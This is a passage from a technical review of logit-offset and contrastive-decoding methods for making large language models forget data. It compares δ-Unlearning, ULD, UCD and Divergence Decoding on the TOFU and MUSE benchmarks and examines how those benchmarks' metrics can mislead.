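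Only the clean auxiliary was trained on the retain set, so the two auxiliaries differ in more than their exposure to the forget set. Suppose a question about a retained author has two possible answers, and the target model assigns the right one a probability of 90%. The clean auxiliary, which was trained on this author, assigns it 80%, while the contaminated one assigns it 20%. At α = 1, the offset raises the target model's probability for the right answer from 90% to 99%. UCD can therefore strengthen retained knowledge as well as suppress the forget set.

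This may explain why UCD, surprisingly, scored higher on model utility than the retrained model on TOFU with a 5% forget set. Suriyakumar and colleagues credit contrastive decoding, which other researchers have found to improve text quality. But part of the utility score comes from questions about retained authors, so the training data alone could have produced some of the gain. Either way, if a system answers retained questions better than the retrained model, it also departs from the standard of resembling that model.

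Contrastive suppression (UCS), the variant that never raises a token's score, uses the same two auxiliaries:

corrected score = log target(y) − α × max(log contaminated(y) − log clean(y), 0)

When the clean auxiliary gives a token the higher probability, the maximum is zero and the token's score doesn't change. (The paper prints this formula without α, although the text beside it describes α as a setting to choose.) UCS should use log-probabilities, because a constant added to all of one model's raw logits would shift the cut-off at zero. If all the contaminated auxiliary's logits were 2 higher, for example, the formula would also penalise tokens that the clean auxiliary slightly preferred. UCD can use raw logits because softmax removes any such constant.

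### How clean does the clean model have to be?

Ordinary training is simple, but UCD depends on a base model that has not already learned the forget set. If the base model has learned it, training one copy on the retain set won't remove that knowledge, and the supposedly clean auxiliary model will still predict the unwanted text.

Suppose the next word in a copyrighted passage has a probability of 98% in the target model and 95% in the contaminated auxiliary. A clean auxiliary that had never seen the book might give that word 5%, in which case the offset at α = 1 would bring the target's 98% down to 12%. An auxiliary whose base had read the book might give it 70%. The same offset would then leave the word at 86%, and the system would probably go on reciting the passage. (These numbers are invented.)

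The benchmarks mostly avoid this problem. TOFU uses fictional authors, so no model released before the benchmark could have been trained on information about them. MUSE, the other benchmark that Suriyakumar and colleagues use, has a news task built from BBC articles published after Llama 2's training data ends. They left out its second task, which uses the Harry Potter books, because they said getting a clean model would have meant training a Llama 2 model from scratch.

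Real removal requests probably look more like the Harry Potter case. If the large model's web crawl included the Wikipedia article about the private individual, the training data of most small models released around the same time may well include it too. A developer might find an older small model whose training ended before the article appeared. Otherwise, the developer has to filter the training corpus and train a small model on what is left. That takes much less compute than retraining the target model, but the filtered corpus may still contain text about the next person who requests removal, and the small model would then have been trained on that text.

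A fallback is to run several gradient-based unlearning methods on a small contaminated model and use the best result as the clean auxiliary. This brings back the difficulties that ordinary training was meant to avoid. The developer again has to choose an objective and decide when to stop, and a small model that unlearns badly will produce a bad offset. The fallback resembles δ-Unlearning, except that the unlearning loss would apply to the small model's own output, so it would not depend on what the target model has learned.

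### Divergence Decoding: keeping the comparison fair

Merchant and Levy also use ordinary training for Divergence Decoding, but the training data varies with the benchmark. On MUSE News, as in UCD, they train one auxiliary model on the forget set and the other on the retain set. On TOFU, they train the contaminated auxiliary on both sets and the clean one only on the retain set.

They changed the pattern because TOFU's retain set is about nine times as large as its forget set. If one auxiliary were trained on 400 examples and the other on 3,600, training would move them different distances from their starting point, and the offset would include that difference as well as the content of the forget set. Training the contaminated auxiliary on both sets makes the two runs nearly the same size, so they differ mainly in the examples to be forgotten. The pair also matches the large models better,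 since the target has learned both sets and the retrained model would have learned only the retain set. The same argument counts against UCD's recipe whenever the two sets are very unequal in size.

For TOFU, Merchant and Levy took their auxiliary models from the Open-Unlearning project, which maintains shared code and models for these benchmarks. The project provides one-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the full data and on the retain set alone. For MUSE, they fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model for ten epochs, choosing the learning rate so that the loss fell by about half.

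Larger auxiliary models needed a smaller α on TOFU but not on MUSE's questions, where the best α rose from 0.8 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 1.0 for a 2.7-billion-parameter one. Each model size had its own learning rate, so how large the shift was depended on the training as well as on the model. A developer therefore has to search for α again whenever the auxiliaries change.

### Banning tokens by rank

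The rank version uses the same trained auxiliaries and bans its k tokens by setting the target's logits for them to minus infinity. The ranking has to compare the two small models with each other, because comparing the target with the clean auxiliary would also select tokens that the target assigns more probability only because it is larger and has learned more. In the earlier question about the capital of France, where the target gave Paris 97% and the small models gave it 70%, Paris would be the first token banned.

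Setting a banned token's logit to minus infinity works for generating text but causes problems in testing. Some privacy tests use the loss on the forget set to judge whether the model was trained on it, and a banned token has infinite loss. Merchant and Levy therefore give banned tokens the kth largest logit from the target's original output. With k = 20, each banned token gets the same logit as the target's twentieth-ranked token.

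At k = 1 this substitute does nothing useful, because the largest original logit belongs to the target's top-ranked token, which keeps its score even if it is the unwanted answer. The reported privacy score at k = 1 is 0.38, the same as for the target model without any offset. It rises to 0.81 at k = 20 with the one-billion-parameter auxiliaries. So the privacy tests measure a slightly different system from the one that generates the text, and the difference is greatest when k is small.

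### Counting words instead of training a network

The smallest auxiliary models in any of these papers are Merchant and Levy's trigram models, which are not neural networks. They count how often each token follows a given pair of tokens. When a pair is new, the model uses counts for a shorter context, a scheme called Stupid Backoff. Training requires only one counting pass through the text, with no loss function or gradients. The developer can also calculate the scores in advance, so decoding needs only a lookup.

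These counts contain little besides exact word sequences, so they are well suited to blocking copied text. On MUSE's test of verbatim copying, banning one token at each step worked best. On its questions, the best α was 10, at least ten times the values for the neural auxiliaries. The counts may have reflected the shift in the target model only weakly, so that it had to be amplified a lot.

### What each recipe demands

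| | δ-Unlearning | ULD | UCD | Divergence Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models to train | One small copy | One assistant | Two small models | Two small models, or two sets of word counts |
| Training loss | Any unlearning loss, on the combined output | Ordinary loss on the forget set, uniformity loss on the retain set | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, or none for word counts |
| Needed from the target during training | Its logits | Its first eight layers | Nothing | Nothing |
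| Clean model | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Auxiliaries running at decoding time | Two | One | Two | Two |

If a clean small model is available, UCD and Divergence Decoding are the easiest to set up, because fine-tuning a small model is routine and the developer doesn't have to guard against a loss that grows without bound. Divergence Decoding's choice of data on TOFU seems the better default when the forget set is small, as it usually will be, though it requires training both auxiliary models on the retain set.

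ULD needs no clean model and uses half as many auxiliary models, but its data must be prepared more carefully. The developer has to produce paraphrases and plausible wrong answers, choose β, and add a filter to keep nonsense out of the output.

All three of these methods train an auxiliary model to reproduce the forget set and keep it running for as long as the system is in use. After a privacy request, a second model would therefore contain the person's details, and anyone who could query it directly might extract them. In δ-Unlearning, the trainable copy instead learns to avoid the forget-set answers. Huang and colleagues count it as an advantage that the developer doesn't have to store sensitive data after training, although the target model still contains what it learned.

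δ-Unlearning also makes the fewest demands on what the developer has to begin with. Someone who can see only the target model's logits, and who has no clean small model, can still use it. The main alternative in that position would be to train a ULD assistant from some other small model with the same vocabulary, which Ji and colleagues didn't test.

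## Does an offset do less damage than fine-tuning the large model?

An offset leaves the target model's weights unchanged, but it can still worsen answers unrelated to the forget set. Huang and colleagues measured this damage by comparing the same unlearning objectives applied directly to the large model and through an offset. Ji and colleagues compared ULD with a range of fine-tuning methods. Both papers rely mainly on Llama 2 models, so their results are early evidence. A 2026 re-test of both methods gave different results. Both papers also use the TOFU benchmark, and several of their conclusions depend on how its scores work.

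### How TOFU scores forgetting and damage

Maini and colleagues invented the authors in TOFU so that a model could learn about them only from TOFU's own data. They gave GPT-4 a birthplace, birth year, genre and other details for each of 200 authors and asked for 20 questions and answers about each one. Without those details, GPT-4 mostly produced authors born in the 1970s who wrote books with "echoes" or "shadows" in the title. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Retraining takes little compute here because it only means fine-tuning the same starting model again without those authors.

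The benchmark has four sets of questions. One covers the forgotten authors. The other three cover the retained invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, in order of increasing distance from the forget set.

ROUGE-L recall finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the number of words in the reference. The reference answer about Hina Ameen, the author from the earlier example, is "Hina Ameen primarily contributes to the geology genre." After unlearning, the model's answer began "Hina Ameen works primarily in the genre of mythology." Five of the reference's eight words appear there in order, so this sentence scores 63% although the genre is wrong. A model that was never trained on the authors typically scores just under 40%, and a score near zero usually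 means a refusal or gibberish.

The probability metric is the probability the model gives to the reference answer, adjusted for length by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens. For questions about real authors and world facts, it is the right answer's share of the total probability given to several answer choices, so scores in the forties are normal there even before unlearning.

The truth ratio compares wrong answers with the right one:

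truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded right answer

with each probability again averaged per token. Maini and colleagues reword the right answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. If the wrong answers average 0.15 and the right one gets 0.30, the ratio is 0.5. On the three sets that the model should remember, the score is 1 minus the ratio, or zero if that is negative.

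Forget quality, the p-value mentioned earlier, comes from the truth ratios. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the unlearned model's ratios on all the forget-set questions with the retrained model's. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the share of each model's ratios that fall below the cut-off, and it uses the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

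This makes the test easier to pass when the forget set is small. With the 40 questions of the 1% split, a gap of up to about 30 percentage points still gives a p-value above 0.05. With the 400 questions of the 10% split, the gap can be only about 10 points. Researchers also shouldn't rank methods by how far their p-values exceed 0.05, because two models with identical distributions would produce p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that forget quality changes significantly depending on whether the test uses the original reference answers or reworded ones.

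Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which are the three metrics on each of the three sets that the model should remember. The harmonic mean is 9 divided by the sum of the numbers' reciprocals. Maini and colleagues chose it so that one very low number would reduce the total more than it would in an ordinary average.

### One objective, applied two ways

Huang and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as the target and the 7-billion version for both auxiliary models, and set α to 1. The forget set was the 5% split, which contains 10 authors. For each of their four unlearning objectives, they adjusted the learning rate until the ROUGE score on the forget set was close to the retrained model's 38.9. The resulting scores ranged from 36.3 to 39.8. All figures in this table are percentages.

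| Method | Probability of forgotten answers | ROUGE, retained authors | ROUGE, real authors | ROUGE, world facts | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.3 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 62.1 |
| Retrained model | 15.2 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 62.9 |
| Gradient ascent, direct | 3.4 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient ascent, offset | 15.2 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 | 48.6 |
| Gradient difference, direct | 2.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
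| Gradient difference, offset | 6.2 | 53.4 | 60.6 | 83.2 | 50.5 |
| KL minimization, direct | 3.1 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 83.3 | 33.5 |
| KL minimization, offset | 14.1 | 46.1 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 50.4 |
| Relabelling, direct | 92.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 | 56.1 |
| Relabelling, offset | 91.5 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 | 58.6 |

With gradient ascent and KL minimization, the offset damaged answers about real authors far less than direct tuning did, scoring more than 20 points higher. Neither approach lost much on world facts. With all four objectives, however, the offset scored lower than direct tuning on the retained invented authors.

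Gradient ascent through an offset scores 41.0 ROUGE on the 190 authors the system was supposed to keep, close to the 38.9 the retrained model scores on authors it has never seen. By this measure, the system had lost those 190 authors almost as completely as the 10 it was supposed to forget. Its offset seems to have suppressed answers about invented authors in general.

The probability of the retained answers gives the opposite ranking. It was 97.9% before unlearning, and gradient ascent reduced it to 8.0% when applied directly and 26.1% when applied through the offset. A model can do better on ROUGE and worse on probability because a few very unlikely tokens can sharply lower the per-token geometric mean. If one token in five has a probability of one in 100,000 and the model is certain of the rest, the mean is 10%, but most of the words in the answer may still be right. Direct gradient ascent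 may have had a similar effect on the retained answers.

That one number also accounts for nearly all of the offset's lead in model utility. If direct tuning's 8.0 were 26.1 and its other eight numbers stayed the same, its utility would rise from 32.7 to 48.0, against 48.6 for the offset. The same is true of KL minimization, where the corresponding probabilities were 8.4% and 27.9%. The offset did beat direct tuning by more than 15 points with these two objectives, as Huang and colleagues report, but most of that margin arises because model utility is a harmonic mean, which one very low score pulls down sharply. With gradient difference, which trains on the retained answers themselves, direct tuning scored slightly higher.

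The offset and direct fine-tuning differed less outside TOFU. Huang and colleagues ran four multiple-choice tests, two on science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA) and two on everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and WinoGrande). The target model averaged 51.6% before unlearning. With KL minimization, the average fell to 48.7% after direct fine-tuning and 50.6% with the offset. With each of the other three objectives, the two approaches scored within a point of each other. Retraining alone moved the OpenBookQA score by 1.6 points, so small differences on a single test mean little.

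### Longer training and stronger offsets

Which method does less damage also depends on how far the unlearning goes. With gradient ascent, the offset at first lowered scores on both forgotten and retained authors faster than direct tuning did. Later in training, direct tuning's score on real authors began to fall, while the offset's stayed fairly stable. Direct tuning might therefore be better for mild unlearning and an offset for extensive unlearning.

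The developer can also change an offset's strength, α, after training. Huang and colleagues took the system they had trained at α = 1 and ran it at other values. At 0.2, it reproduced the reference answer about Hina Ameen word for word. At 1, the answer was fluent but wrong. At 2, the grammar broke down, and at 5 the output included invented words such as "introsvosity". The forget-set ROUGE score at α = 5 was below 10, far under the retrained model's, but scores on the other three sets were also poor.

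As the offset strength α rose, ROUGE fell on both the retained and the forgotten authors, and it fell less on real authors and world facts. Lowering α to recover the retained authors would therefore also bring back the forgotten ones. If the offset suppresses content that should be kept, changing its strength can't correct that, and the developer has to retrain the auxiliary model.

### Same ROUGE, different models

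Huang and colleagues sensibly matched the methods on ROUGE. A model that outputs gibberish gets an excellent forgetting score, so comparing damage only makes sense at a similar level of forgetting. But models with the same ROUGE score can differ greatly in other ways.

Relabelling is the clearest case. Its ROUGE scores of 36.3 and 38.1 are slightly better than the target of 38.9, yet the model still gives the forgotten answers a probability of over 90% per token. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because relabelling is the only one of the four objectives that never explicitly lowers the probability of the original answer. A refusal only has to be more likely than the answer at the first token. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and relabelling cuts the first token's probability to 20% but leaves the other 19 at 99%. The model will usually begin a refusal, but the answer's average probability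 per token is still 91%. A user who supplied the first word of the answer would probably get the rest.

The average can also combine different kinds of responses. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a similar method that trained the model to refuse scored about 4 on forget-set ROUGE. A score of 36 to 38 therefore probably means that the relabelled models refused many of the questions and answered others much as before. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports similar numbers for two methods that train a model to prefer refusals, with ROUGE scores of 36 and 38 and a forgotten-answer probability of 84%.

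Gradient ascent has the opposite problem. At equal ROUGE, direct tuning had pushed the forgotten answers down to 3.4%, well below the retrained model's 15.2%, while the offset reached 15.2%. The offset matched the retrained model better, but some of direct tuning's extra damage may come from going further. If Huang and colleagues had stopped direct tuning at 15.2% too, it would have done less damage, although its ROUGE score on the forget set would probably have been higher.

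None of the eight systems passed forget quality, TOFU's test of forgetting, which the 2025 version of the paper adds. The best result, from KL minimization through an offset, had a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The offset had the higher p-value with every objective except relabelling, but the differences are smaller than the exponents suggest. The p-values imply that the largest gap between the truth-ratio distributions was about 39 percentage points before unlearning, 28 after direct gradient ascent and 26 after gradient ascent through the offset. Passing required a gap below about 14. Relabelling through an offset had a p-value of 3.0 × 10⁻¹³, hardly different from the 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ of the model before unlearning.

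Researchers who leave out the comparison with a retrained model miss failures like these. *Position* (2026) finds that several later papers use TOFU without this comparison and count a method as successful when the model stops reproducing the answer. Relabelling would do well by that standard whenever the model refuses. Other researchers have added safeguards, such as the fluency score in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), which penalises gibberish answers to questions about the forget set.

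### Smaller auxiliary models

The auxiliaries in the main experiment were more than half the size of the target, so it was an easy test of whether small models can guide a large one. The 2025 version adds a harder test, in which the target is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the auxiliaries have 3 billion, 1.5 billion or 0.5 billion parameters. All the systems used gradient ascent, again with matched ROUGE scores.

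Direct tuning left a model utility of 37.8, compared with 58.8 for the retrained model. The offsets left 52.2 with the largest auxiliaries, 49.1 with the middle-sized ones and 48.8 with the smallest, which are one-fourteenth the size of the target. Even the smallest therefore preserved 11 points more than direct tuning. However, Huang and colleagues don't give the nine numbers behind these scores, and one very low probability may again account for much of the difference.

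The forget quality result from Llama 2 reversed, with direct tuning doing better than the offsets. Direct tuning had a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, while the offsets ranged from 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ down to 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the smallest auxiliaries did worst. Huang and colleagues explain that weak auxiliaries behave very differently from the target during unlearning. That doesn't explain why the 3-billion pair did worse than the 1.5-billion pair and left the forgotten answers at 37%, compared with 11.6% for the retrained model. Part of the 3-billion pair's high utility may reflect weaker unlearning.

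### ULD against fine-tuning

Ji and colleagues tested ULD on all three TOFU splits, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that Maini and colleagues had fine-tuned on the invented authors. They trained each method for ten epochs and reported the epoch with the highest forget quality. The table shows some of their results, with utility on a scale from 0 to 1. "Offset" is their own version of δ-Unlearning.

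| Method | Forget quality, 1% | 5% | 10% | Utility, 1% | 5% | 10% | ROUGE on retained authors, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 98.2 |
| KL minimization, direct | 0.40 | 0.14 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 18.6 |
| KL minimization, offset | 0.27 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.52 | 0 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 15.3 |
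| NPO with L(retain) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 41.1 |
| NPO with KL term, direct | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 22.9 |
| NPO with KL term, offset | 0.41 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 34.8 |
| ULD | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 85.9 |

ULD passed the forgetting test on all three splits and kept model utility at 0.62 on each. Its forget quality on the 10% split is 0.48 in the preprint and 0.52 in the published table, but both are passes. NPO plus L(retain) was the only fine-tuning method in the table that passed on all three splits with utility above 0.4 each time. On the 10% split, however, its ROUGE score on retained authors was 41.1, about what a model would score on authors it had never seen, while ULD's was 85.9.

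The abstract says that ULD loses none of the model's utility, while baselines may lose 17% on average for comparable forget quality. The text attributes the 17% to NPO, but the table gives that average for NPO with L(retain). NPO alone lost about 48%. ULD's ROUGE score on retained authors did fall, from 98.2 to 93.4 on the 5% split and to 85.9 on the 10% split. Model utility is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on its lowest numbers, so it magnified the damage from direct gradient ascent but barely reflects this loss. In Huang and colleagues' figures for the Llama 2 model before unlearning, taking 12 points off the same ROUGE score would lower utility by less than one point.

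Choosing each method's epoch by forget quality probably makes the fine-tuning methods look more destructive than they need to be. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.68 on the 5% split when its utility was down to 0.19. An earlier epoch might have passed the test with more utility left, and a p-value of 0.68 is no better than one of 0.3. ULD's utility hardly changed during training, so the choice of epoch did not hurt it. That stability is an advantage for a developer, who would have no retrained model to help choose an epoch.

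A model can also pass the forget-quality test while obviously leaking training data. Ji and colleagues asked for book titles by Takashi Nakamura, an author in the 10% forget set. NPO passed the test with a p-value of 0.09, but its answer included "The Breath Between Waves", a title from the training data. NPO with the KL term also passed, and its answer included two of his titles. ULD made up new ones, as the retrained model did. One question can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model with a p-value above 0.05 can still give answers it was supposed to forget.

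### Why the two papers disagree about δ-Unlearning

On the 5% split with KL minimization, Huang and colleagues report a utility of 50.4 for the offset, or 0.50 on Ji and colleagues' scale, while Ji and colleagues report zero. The difference in ROUGE scores on the forget set may explain the gap. Huang and colleagues tuned their system to 39.6, while Ji and colleagues measured theirs at 1.2, when it had evidently collapsed. Ji and colleagues' offset results therefore show what can happen without a stopping rule, but are little evidence of how δ-Unlearning performs with one.

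The NPO results are more mixed. The offset kept more utility than direct tuning with the same objective, 0.59 against 0.48 on the 5% split and 0.48 against 0.32 on the 10% split, but it failed the forgetting test, which direct tuning passed. In the Qwen results, the offset also caused less damage and less forgetting than direct tuning.

The fine-tuning results also vary between papers. Maini and colleagues found that gradient ascent never reached a p-value of 0.05 on the 1% split, even after ten epochs. Ji and colleagues report a p-value of 0.40 for gradient ascent at the same learning rate. Their NPO scores on this split were also lower than those in the original NPO paper, which they attribute to random seeds. Their results have no error bars because repeating the runs would have taken too much compute. ULD's lead on retained authors is probably too large to be due to chance, but small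 differences in these tables don't support a ranking.

### How much of ULD's lead comes from its data?

ULD also trains on paraphrases of the forget set and versions with wrong answers, and it loses its lead without this extra data. On the 10% split, removing both lowered its forget quality to 1 × 10⁻⁷ and its ROUGE score on retained authors to 34.1. NPO with L(retain) did better on both measures without any extra data.

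The same extra data made the fine-tuning methods worse. For example, the utility of NPO with the KL term fell from 0.32 to 0.08. But this comparison may not be fair, because the extra data includes wrong answers as part of the retain data. ULD trains its assistant to give uniform predictions on these answers, whereas a method that adds L(retain) would train the large model to produce them. Adding only the paraphrases would have been a fairer test. The appendix repeats the comparison, but three of its four ULD rows are identical to rows for the offset baselines, apparently because of a copying error.

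### Forgetting Harry Potter

The second ULD experiment used the Harry Potter books and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the model for one epoch on 400 passages of 512 tokens each, to imitate a model trained on copyrighted text, and then tried to remove what it had learned from those passages. To test the removal, they gave the model the first 200 tokens of an excerpt and compared its continuation with the book. To measure damage, they used six standard multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

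| Method | ROUGE with the book | Perplexity | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the book | 9.0 | 9.8 | 67.2 |
| After fine-tuning, before unlearning | 17.0 | 9.8 | 66.9 |
| KL minimization, direct | 0 | 17.6 | 55.4 |
| KL minimization, offset | 0 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| NPO with L(retain) | 5.8 | 14.9 | 61.8 |
| NPO with KL term, offset | 8.6 | 19.4 | 58.7 |
| ULD | 4.6 | 10.0 | 66.9 |

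ULD caused almost no measurable damage here, while the best fine-tuning method lost about five points of accuracy. This is stronger evidence than TOFU can give that ULD preserves general ability, because the tests are unrelated to authors and the retain data was ordinary web text.

This experiment is weaker evidence about forgetting. The fine-tuned model scored only 17 on ROUGE, so it had memorised little of the text before unlearning. If the model before fine-tuning is the standard, the right score is 9.0, and ULD overshot it. But that model may itself have trained on the books, which makes it a doubtful standard. In the one continuation that Ji and colleagues print, ULD avoided the book's wording but still mentioned Severus and Lord Voldemort, so the offset blocked the passage but not its subject.

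### Training time and the choice of objective

ULD also trained faster. On two A100 GPUs, an epoch took less than a third as long as one of NPO, which Ji and colleagues call the most efficient baseline with comparable forgetting. ULD is faster because its assistant is small and trained with LoRA. Training the fine-tuning methods with LoRA as well narrowed the difference in time but made their unlearning less effective. The version of δ-Unlearning in this comparison needed four GPUs because its auxiliaries were as large as the target. Huang and colleagues trained their own system with LoRA on a single A100.

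Unlike the fine-tuning methods, ULD leaves the target's weights unchanged and has an objective with a clear end point. Two further fine-tuning runs on the 10% split help separate the effects of these two differences. One trained the large model towards a uniform distribution on the forget set, which is a bounded objective. With L(retain) added, the model had a utility of 0.56, but its forget quality was 3 × 10⁻²¹ because a retrained model would guess fluently, not at random.

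The other run took the large model's original predictions, raised the logits of every token except the true next one, and trained the model towards the result. It kept a utility of 0.58 and a ROUGE score of 78.4 on retained authors, not far below ULD's 85.9, but it still failed on forget quality, at 2 × 10⁻⁴. So fine-tuning a large model doesn't have to destroy its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Much of the damage in these comparisons seems to come from objectives that lower probabilities without specifying what should replace them, and δ-Unlearning can use those same objectives.

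## How do the methods rank on common benchmarks?

In their developers' tests, UCD and Divergence Decoding both come closer to a retrained model than the fine-tuning methods do. In the one comparison that also includes δ-Unlearning and ULD, those two finish near the bottom, despite good results in their own papers. Both findings call for caution because the ranking depends on how a benchmark combines its scores and on who tunes the methods.

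### What MUSE measures

TOFU tests models with short questions about invented people. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test built from real text. Its News task uses BBC articles collected after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. Its Books task uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and fan wiki articles as the retain set, so a method has to remove the books but keep general knowledge about them. GPT-4 wrote questions and answers for excerpts from each text.

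The benchmark has six criteria. For verbatim memory, the model gets the start of a forget-set passage, and ROUGE compares its continuation with the original. For knowledge memory, ROUGE compares the model's answers to questions about the forget set with the correct answers. The target for both scores is above zero, because a fluent guess shares some words with the true text. On News, a retrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model still scores 20.8 for verbatim memory and 33.1 for knowledge memory.

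Privacy leakage measures whether anyone could tell that the model had trained on the text at all. A model usually finds its training text less surprising than similar text it has never seen. Lee and colleagues therefore compare forget-set articles with held-out articles that played no part in training, using a score based on each article's least likely tokens. They then calculate the AUC, which here is the chance that a random forget-set article looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out one. It is close to 0 for the target model, which has seen every forget-set article, and 0.47 for the retrained model, where 0.5 would be pure chance. The final score is

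privacy leakage = 100 × (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) ÷ AUC of the retrained model

A large negative score means that the texts still look familiar, and a large positive one means that they look stranger than text the model has never seen. A large positive score also reveals that someone tried to remove the texts. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5 and 5.

The other three criteria reflect the developer's concerns: the model's knowledge of the retain set, the change in performance as the forget set grows from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and the change in performance over four successive removal requests.

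None of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested did well on everything. On News, gradient ascent came closest to the privacy range, with a leakage of 5.2, but the model could no longer answer any question about the retained articles. With NPO and L(retain), the model copied almost nothing, but its privacy leakage was 105.8 and it still scored 54.6 on questions about the forget set, down from 63.9 before unlearning. For gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, utility fell as the forget set grew and as unlearning requests accumulated.

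One of the eight methods, Who's Harry Potter, proposed by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich in 2023, already resembled an offset. The developer trains a copy of the target model further on the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in token probabilities. Unlike an offset, it adjusts probabilities rather than logits, and it needs a second full-size model. On Books, it reduced the verbatim score, which measures how closely the model reproduces the novels' text, from 99.8 to 18.0, not far above the retrained model's 14.3. The knowledge score, which measures how well the model answers questions about the novels, only fell from 59.4 to 55.7.

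### UCD on the News task

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran UCD on News with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 target and 7-billion-parameter auxiliary models. The table gives averages over three runs. A good method should match the first row. UCS is the variant that only lowers scores.

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
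| Retrained model | 20.99 | 38.08 | 46.15 | 0 |
| UCD | 20.50 | 36.38 | 43.87 | 9.55 |
| UCS | 27.06 | 39.75 | 46.69 | −80.44 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58.97 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | −23.41 |
| NPO with L(retain) | 1.02 | 28.78 | 34.27 | 64.58 |

UCD is within 2.5 points of the retrained model on all three text scores. Its privacy leakage of 9.55 is outside the accepted range, but it varied by 6.65 between runs and is much smaller than the fine-tuning methods' leakage. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, UCD's leakage corresponds to an AUC of 0.55 and NPO's leakage of 64.58 to 0.82.

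These results may understate how well the fine-tuning methods can perform. In tests by Lee and colleagues on the 7-billion-parameter model, gradient difference scored 27.3 on retained knowledge and NPO with L(retain) scored 40.5. Suriyakumar and colleagues used the benchmark's published code for these methods, but tried four values of α for UCD and reported the best result.

That search also shows that two tests of forgetting can give very different results. At α = 0.5, the verbatim score had already fallen to 26.85, so most of the copying had stopped. But the privacy score was −99.86, so an attacker could still identify the forget-set articles almost perfectly. At α = 1.0, the privacy score rose to 9.55. A developer who checked only the generated text would probably have settled for half the necessary strength. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried no value above 1.0, and the privacy score crosses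 zero somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0, so neither side of the best setting is well explored.

### Is it a success to beat the retrained model?

UCD's largest lead over the retrained model on TOFU was on the 10% split, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 target and 13-billion-parameter auxiliaries. UCD's utility was about 62%, compared with about 45% for the retrained model, and its forget quality was close to the retrained model's. NPO ran out of memory at this size even on eight H200 GPUs, so the comparison lacks the strongest fine-tuning methods.

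A 17-point gap is too large to call a close match, but it may be due more to the retrained model than to UCD. Huang and colleagues' retrained 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a utility of 62.9% on the 5% split, so 45% is surprisingly low for a much larger model.

The appendix to the UCD paper suggests a reason. Its tables for the 13-billion-parameter model include a row labelled "Baseline", which appears to be the retrained model, since it scores only 40% ROUGE on the forgotten authors. It scores hardly better on the retained authors, with 44% on the 5% split and 41% on the 10% split, so it had apparently learned very little about them. Huang and colleagues' retrained model scored 95.8% on the same kind of question.

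UCD's lead on the 5% split comes mostly from its higher scores on the retained authors. The nine average scores in the appendix combine to a utility of about 0.59 for UCD and 0.48 for the baseline. If the baseline had UCD's three scores on the retained authors, its utility would be about 0.57. UCD's scores on these authors also varied a lot between runs, with a ROUGE of 63% give or take 20 points. The result for the 70-billion-parameter model may have the same explanation, but Suriyakumar and colleagues don't report the nine scores for that model.

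The evidence of forgetting still holds with a weak reference model, because the retrained model isn't supposed to have learned the forgotten authors anyway. For one of them, born in Baku, the target model gave the name Elvin Mammadov. The retrained model guessed Leyla Qasimova, and UCD matched its sentence word for word. NPO with L(retain) made up a different author named Leyla. Ideally, UCD should reproduce the large model's uninformed guess, as it does in this selected example.

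### How OpenUnlearning combines its scores

Researchers who use different metrics can each find one on which their own method wins. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) puts TOFU, MUSE and a benchmark on dangerous knowledge into one software framework, with shared code for nine unlearning methods and 16 metrics. For TOFU, it also computes a single overall score, the harmonic mean of three scores on which higher is better.

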